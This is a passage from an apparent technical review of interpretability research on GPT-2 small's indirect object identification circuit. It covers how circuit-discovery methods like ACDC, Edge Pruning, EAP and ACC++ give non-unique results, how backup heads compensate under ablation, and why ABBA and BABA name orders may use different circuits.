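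Circuits varied even without the penalty. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had an overlap of 18.5%. Twenty such runs had 20 edges in common, when we would expect none by chance, so the search favours some edges. ACDC has no random seed, but its circuits changed when Chen and colleagues examined the heads within each layer in a different order. Those circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run.

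Much of this variety seems to come from a weak definition of success. Chen and colleagues count a circuit as correct if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, regardless of the probabilities it gives other words. When they used Edge Pruning with a similar goal, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6%, compared with 34% when the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words.

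Their smallest circuit has three edges: from the word embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from 10.7 to the output. On its own, it chooses the right name on 86.7% of prompts. This is surprising because 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of the right answer.

A likely explanation is that the circuit just counts names. Because nothing feeds its queries and keys, head 10.7 should spread its attention evenly over all tokens. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit should have no clear preference on DoubleIO prompts and choose "John" on TripleIO prompts, whereas GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" on both. The three edges would then solve ordinary IOI prompts by a different method from the one the full model uses.

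Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits without these three edges. They found good circuits for each name order alone, but none that did well on a mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts. The right answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts, so a circuit for one order can succeed by choosing a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated. The separate circuits may therefore not be evidence of two mechanisms.

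Rai and colleagues' ABBA and BABA circuits are less exposed to this problem. Their corrupted prompts keep the first two names and change only the repeated one, so a mechanism that always favours the first name would give the same result on the original and corrupted prompts, and the method would assign it no importance.

Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why different circuits can do equally well. If there are far more possible sets of edges than distinguishable outputs, some sets must produce nearly the same output. This assumes that the effects of edges roughly add up. The number of distinguishable outputs also grows exponentially with the number of prompts, so a large and varied set of prompts makes it much harder for the possible sets of edges to far outnumber the outputs.

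They found that EAP circuits differed when only the names in the prompts changed. They interpreted this as a flaw in EAP, because the names should not matter to the task. Some of the change could be real, given how much exact edge effects vary, but EAP is too noisy to show that the model uses different circuits for different names.

The non-uniqueness results most weaken comparisons between the edges of two trained circuits. If an ABBA circuit and a BABA circuit overlapped by 18%, they would overlap no less than the circuits from two runs on the same prompts. The name-order clusters don't have this problem, because neither ACC++ nor EAP-IG starts from a random seed. Patching the S-inhibition heads also avoids it, because it doesn't involve choosing a circuit.

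### When other heads compensate

Ablation can also mislead because other heads may compensate for a removed one. For example, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. If other heads compensate more on one prompt than on another, a name mover will seem to matter less on the first prompt, even if it normally contributes equally to both.

Wang and colleagues thought that the backup name movers became active only after the main ones were removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these heads already respond to the name movers in the normal model, so there is no need to assume that removal switches them on.

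To test this, they paired each IOI prompt with a copy in which the two names trade places throughout. They then set the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 to points on the line between their values on the two prompts:

output = midpoint + (λ/2) · (original value − partner's value)

The dose λ is 1 for the original value and −1 for the partner's. At 0, the output contains no information about which of the two names is the answer. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference, and fitted a straight line:

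contribution = constant + γ · λ

For seven of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11, the contribution rose in a straight line as the name movers' signal weakened, and γ was negative for all seven. The contribution of a backup head that switches on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others, with 38 of 40 averages within two standard errors.

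Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the largest response (γ = −0.886), followed by backup head 11.2 (γ = −0.127). Head 10.7 accounts for about 71% of the sum of the seven slopes, so much of the apparent repair may come from this head suppressing the right answer less, rather than from backup heads copying it. This division is rough because the heads also affect each other.

The result covers a small set of heads and doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the altered name movers, so they couldn't respond. The fit also depends heavily on including the unaltered model as one of the doses. Without it, two of the heads the intervention can reach no longer pass the test for a nonzero γ, and head 8.10, which it can't reach, starts to pass.

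Ahmad and colleagues also used the dose scale to examine mean ablation. Replacing a head's output with a fixed value gives the following dose:

λ = 2 · (replacement − midpoint) / (original value − partner's value)

Suppose, for simplicity, that a head's output is a single number with an average of 1.5. If the output is 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner, replacing it with the average gives a dose of −0.5. If the outputs are 2.1 and 1.9, the same replacement gives a dose of −5, because the average is far outside the range between them. Mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

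Researchers could easily mistake such a difference in dose for a difference in how the model handles two prompts, which is another reason to be careful with ablation results for particular names. The risk is probably greatest when the model represents the two names similarly, because the original and partner values then differ little.

This is less of a problem for experiments that patch in values from the reversed name order. They replace the heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on a real, closely matched prompt, so the size of the change isn't arbitrary. Other heads may still compensate, but that would usually make the effect of name order look smaller.

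The response of head 10.7 might also help explain why the published circuit scores over 100% when Miller and colleagues ablate connections. If the test cuts the connections from heads 9.6 and 9.9 to 10.7, then 10.7 suppresses the right answer less.

### Methods that fail in different ways

The table compares the main ways in which each kind of method can go wrong.

| Method | Can suggest a false difference if | Can miss a real difference if |
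| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing with ACC++ | A signal is close to the threshold | Only the sign or strength of a signal changes |
| Ablation | The dose or the compensation varies between prompts | It removes the evidence that makes the prompts differ |
| Transfer between prompts | The search finds a poor circuit | The same connections carry different information |

Ablation can hide a difference, as in S2 Hacking, which kept the published circuit's score high on prompts where the model did much worse.

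The effect of name order has the strongest support because all three approaches show a difference. ACC++ circuits cluster by name order without any ablated reference prompts. Patching the S-inhibition heads from a prompt with the opposite order reverses the model's preference, and this result doesn't depend on a threshold for choosing edges. The ABBA circuit also performs badly on BABA prompts, both with EAP-IG and with direct ablation. One of these results could be an artefact, but unrelated errors would be unlikely to all produce a difference between name orders.

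For the 15 original wordings, most of the evidence is a failure to find differences, which could mean that the methods aren't sensitive enough. But ACC++ grouped the same prompts by wording in Pythia-160M, so it can detect such differences. This makes the lack of wording clusters in GPT-2 small more convincing.

Evidence about names is weaker because few experiments vary the names alone. GPT-2 small has trouble with names such as Lisa regardless of the method used to find circuits, but this doesn't show what causes the trouble. The published circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's errors under both mean and resample ablation, so the failure probably isn't an artefact of one replacement value, although those errors aren't due to names alone.

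### How the same heads can form different circuits

Nainani and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small reuses all the heads of the published circuit when both names are repeated. Franco and colleagues concluded that ABBA and BABA prompts get different circuits. It seems strange that adding a whole sentence should preserve the circuit when swapping two names does not. But the two claims are about different things:

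| | "All heads are reused" | "ABBA and BABA differ" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Both names repeated | Only the subject repeated |
| Comparison | With ordinary IOI prompts | Between the two name orders |
| Method | Path patching, averaged over prompts | ACC++, one prompt at a time |
| Level of detail | Heads and the connections between them | Also the directions that heads read |

Nainani and colleagues' experiments could show that the same heads matter, but not whether those heads received the same information. Franco and colleagues examined that information and found that it differed more between the two name orders than the choice of heads did, which is compatible with Nainani and colleagues' result.

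The reuse of heads is also more meaningful here than in Chen and colleagues' large circuits. Path patching on DoubleIO prompts picked out the same four S-inhibition heads from the model's 144, which would almost never happen by chance. Reuse between the two name orders isn't quite complete, but most of the main heads are the same.

Wang and colleagues' patching experiment shows how both claims can be true. The same four S-inhibition heads can make either "Mary" or "John" the model's more likely answer, depending on the name order in the prompt their outputs were taken from.
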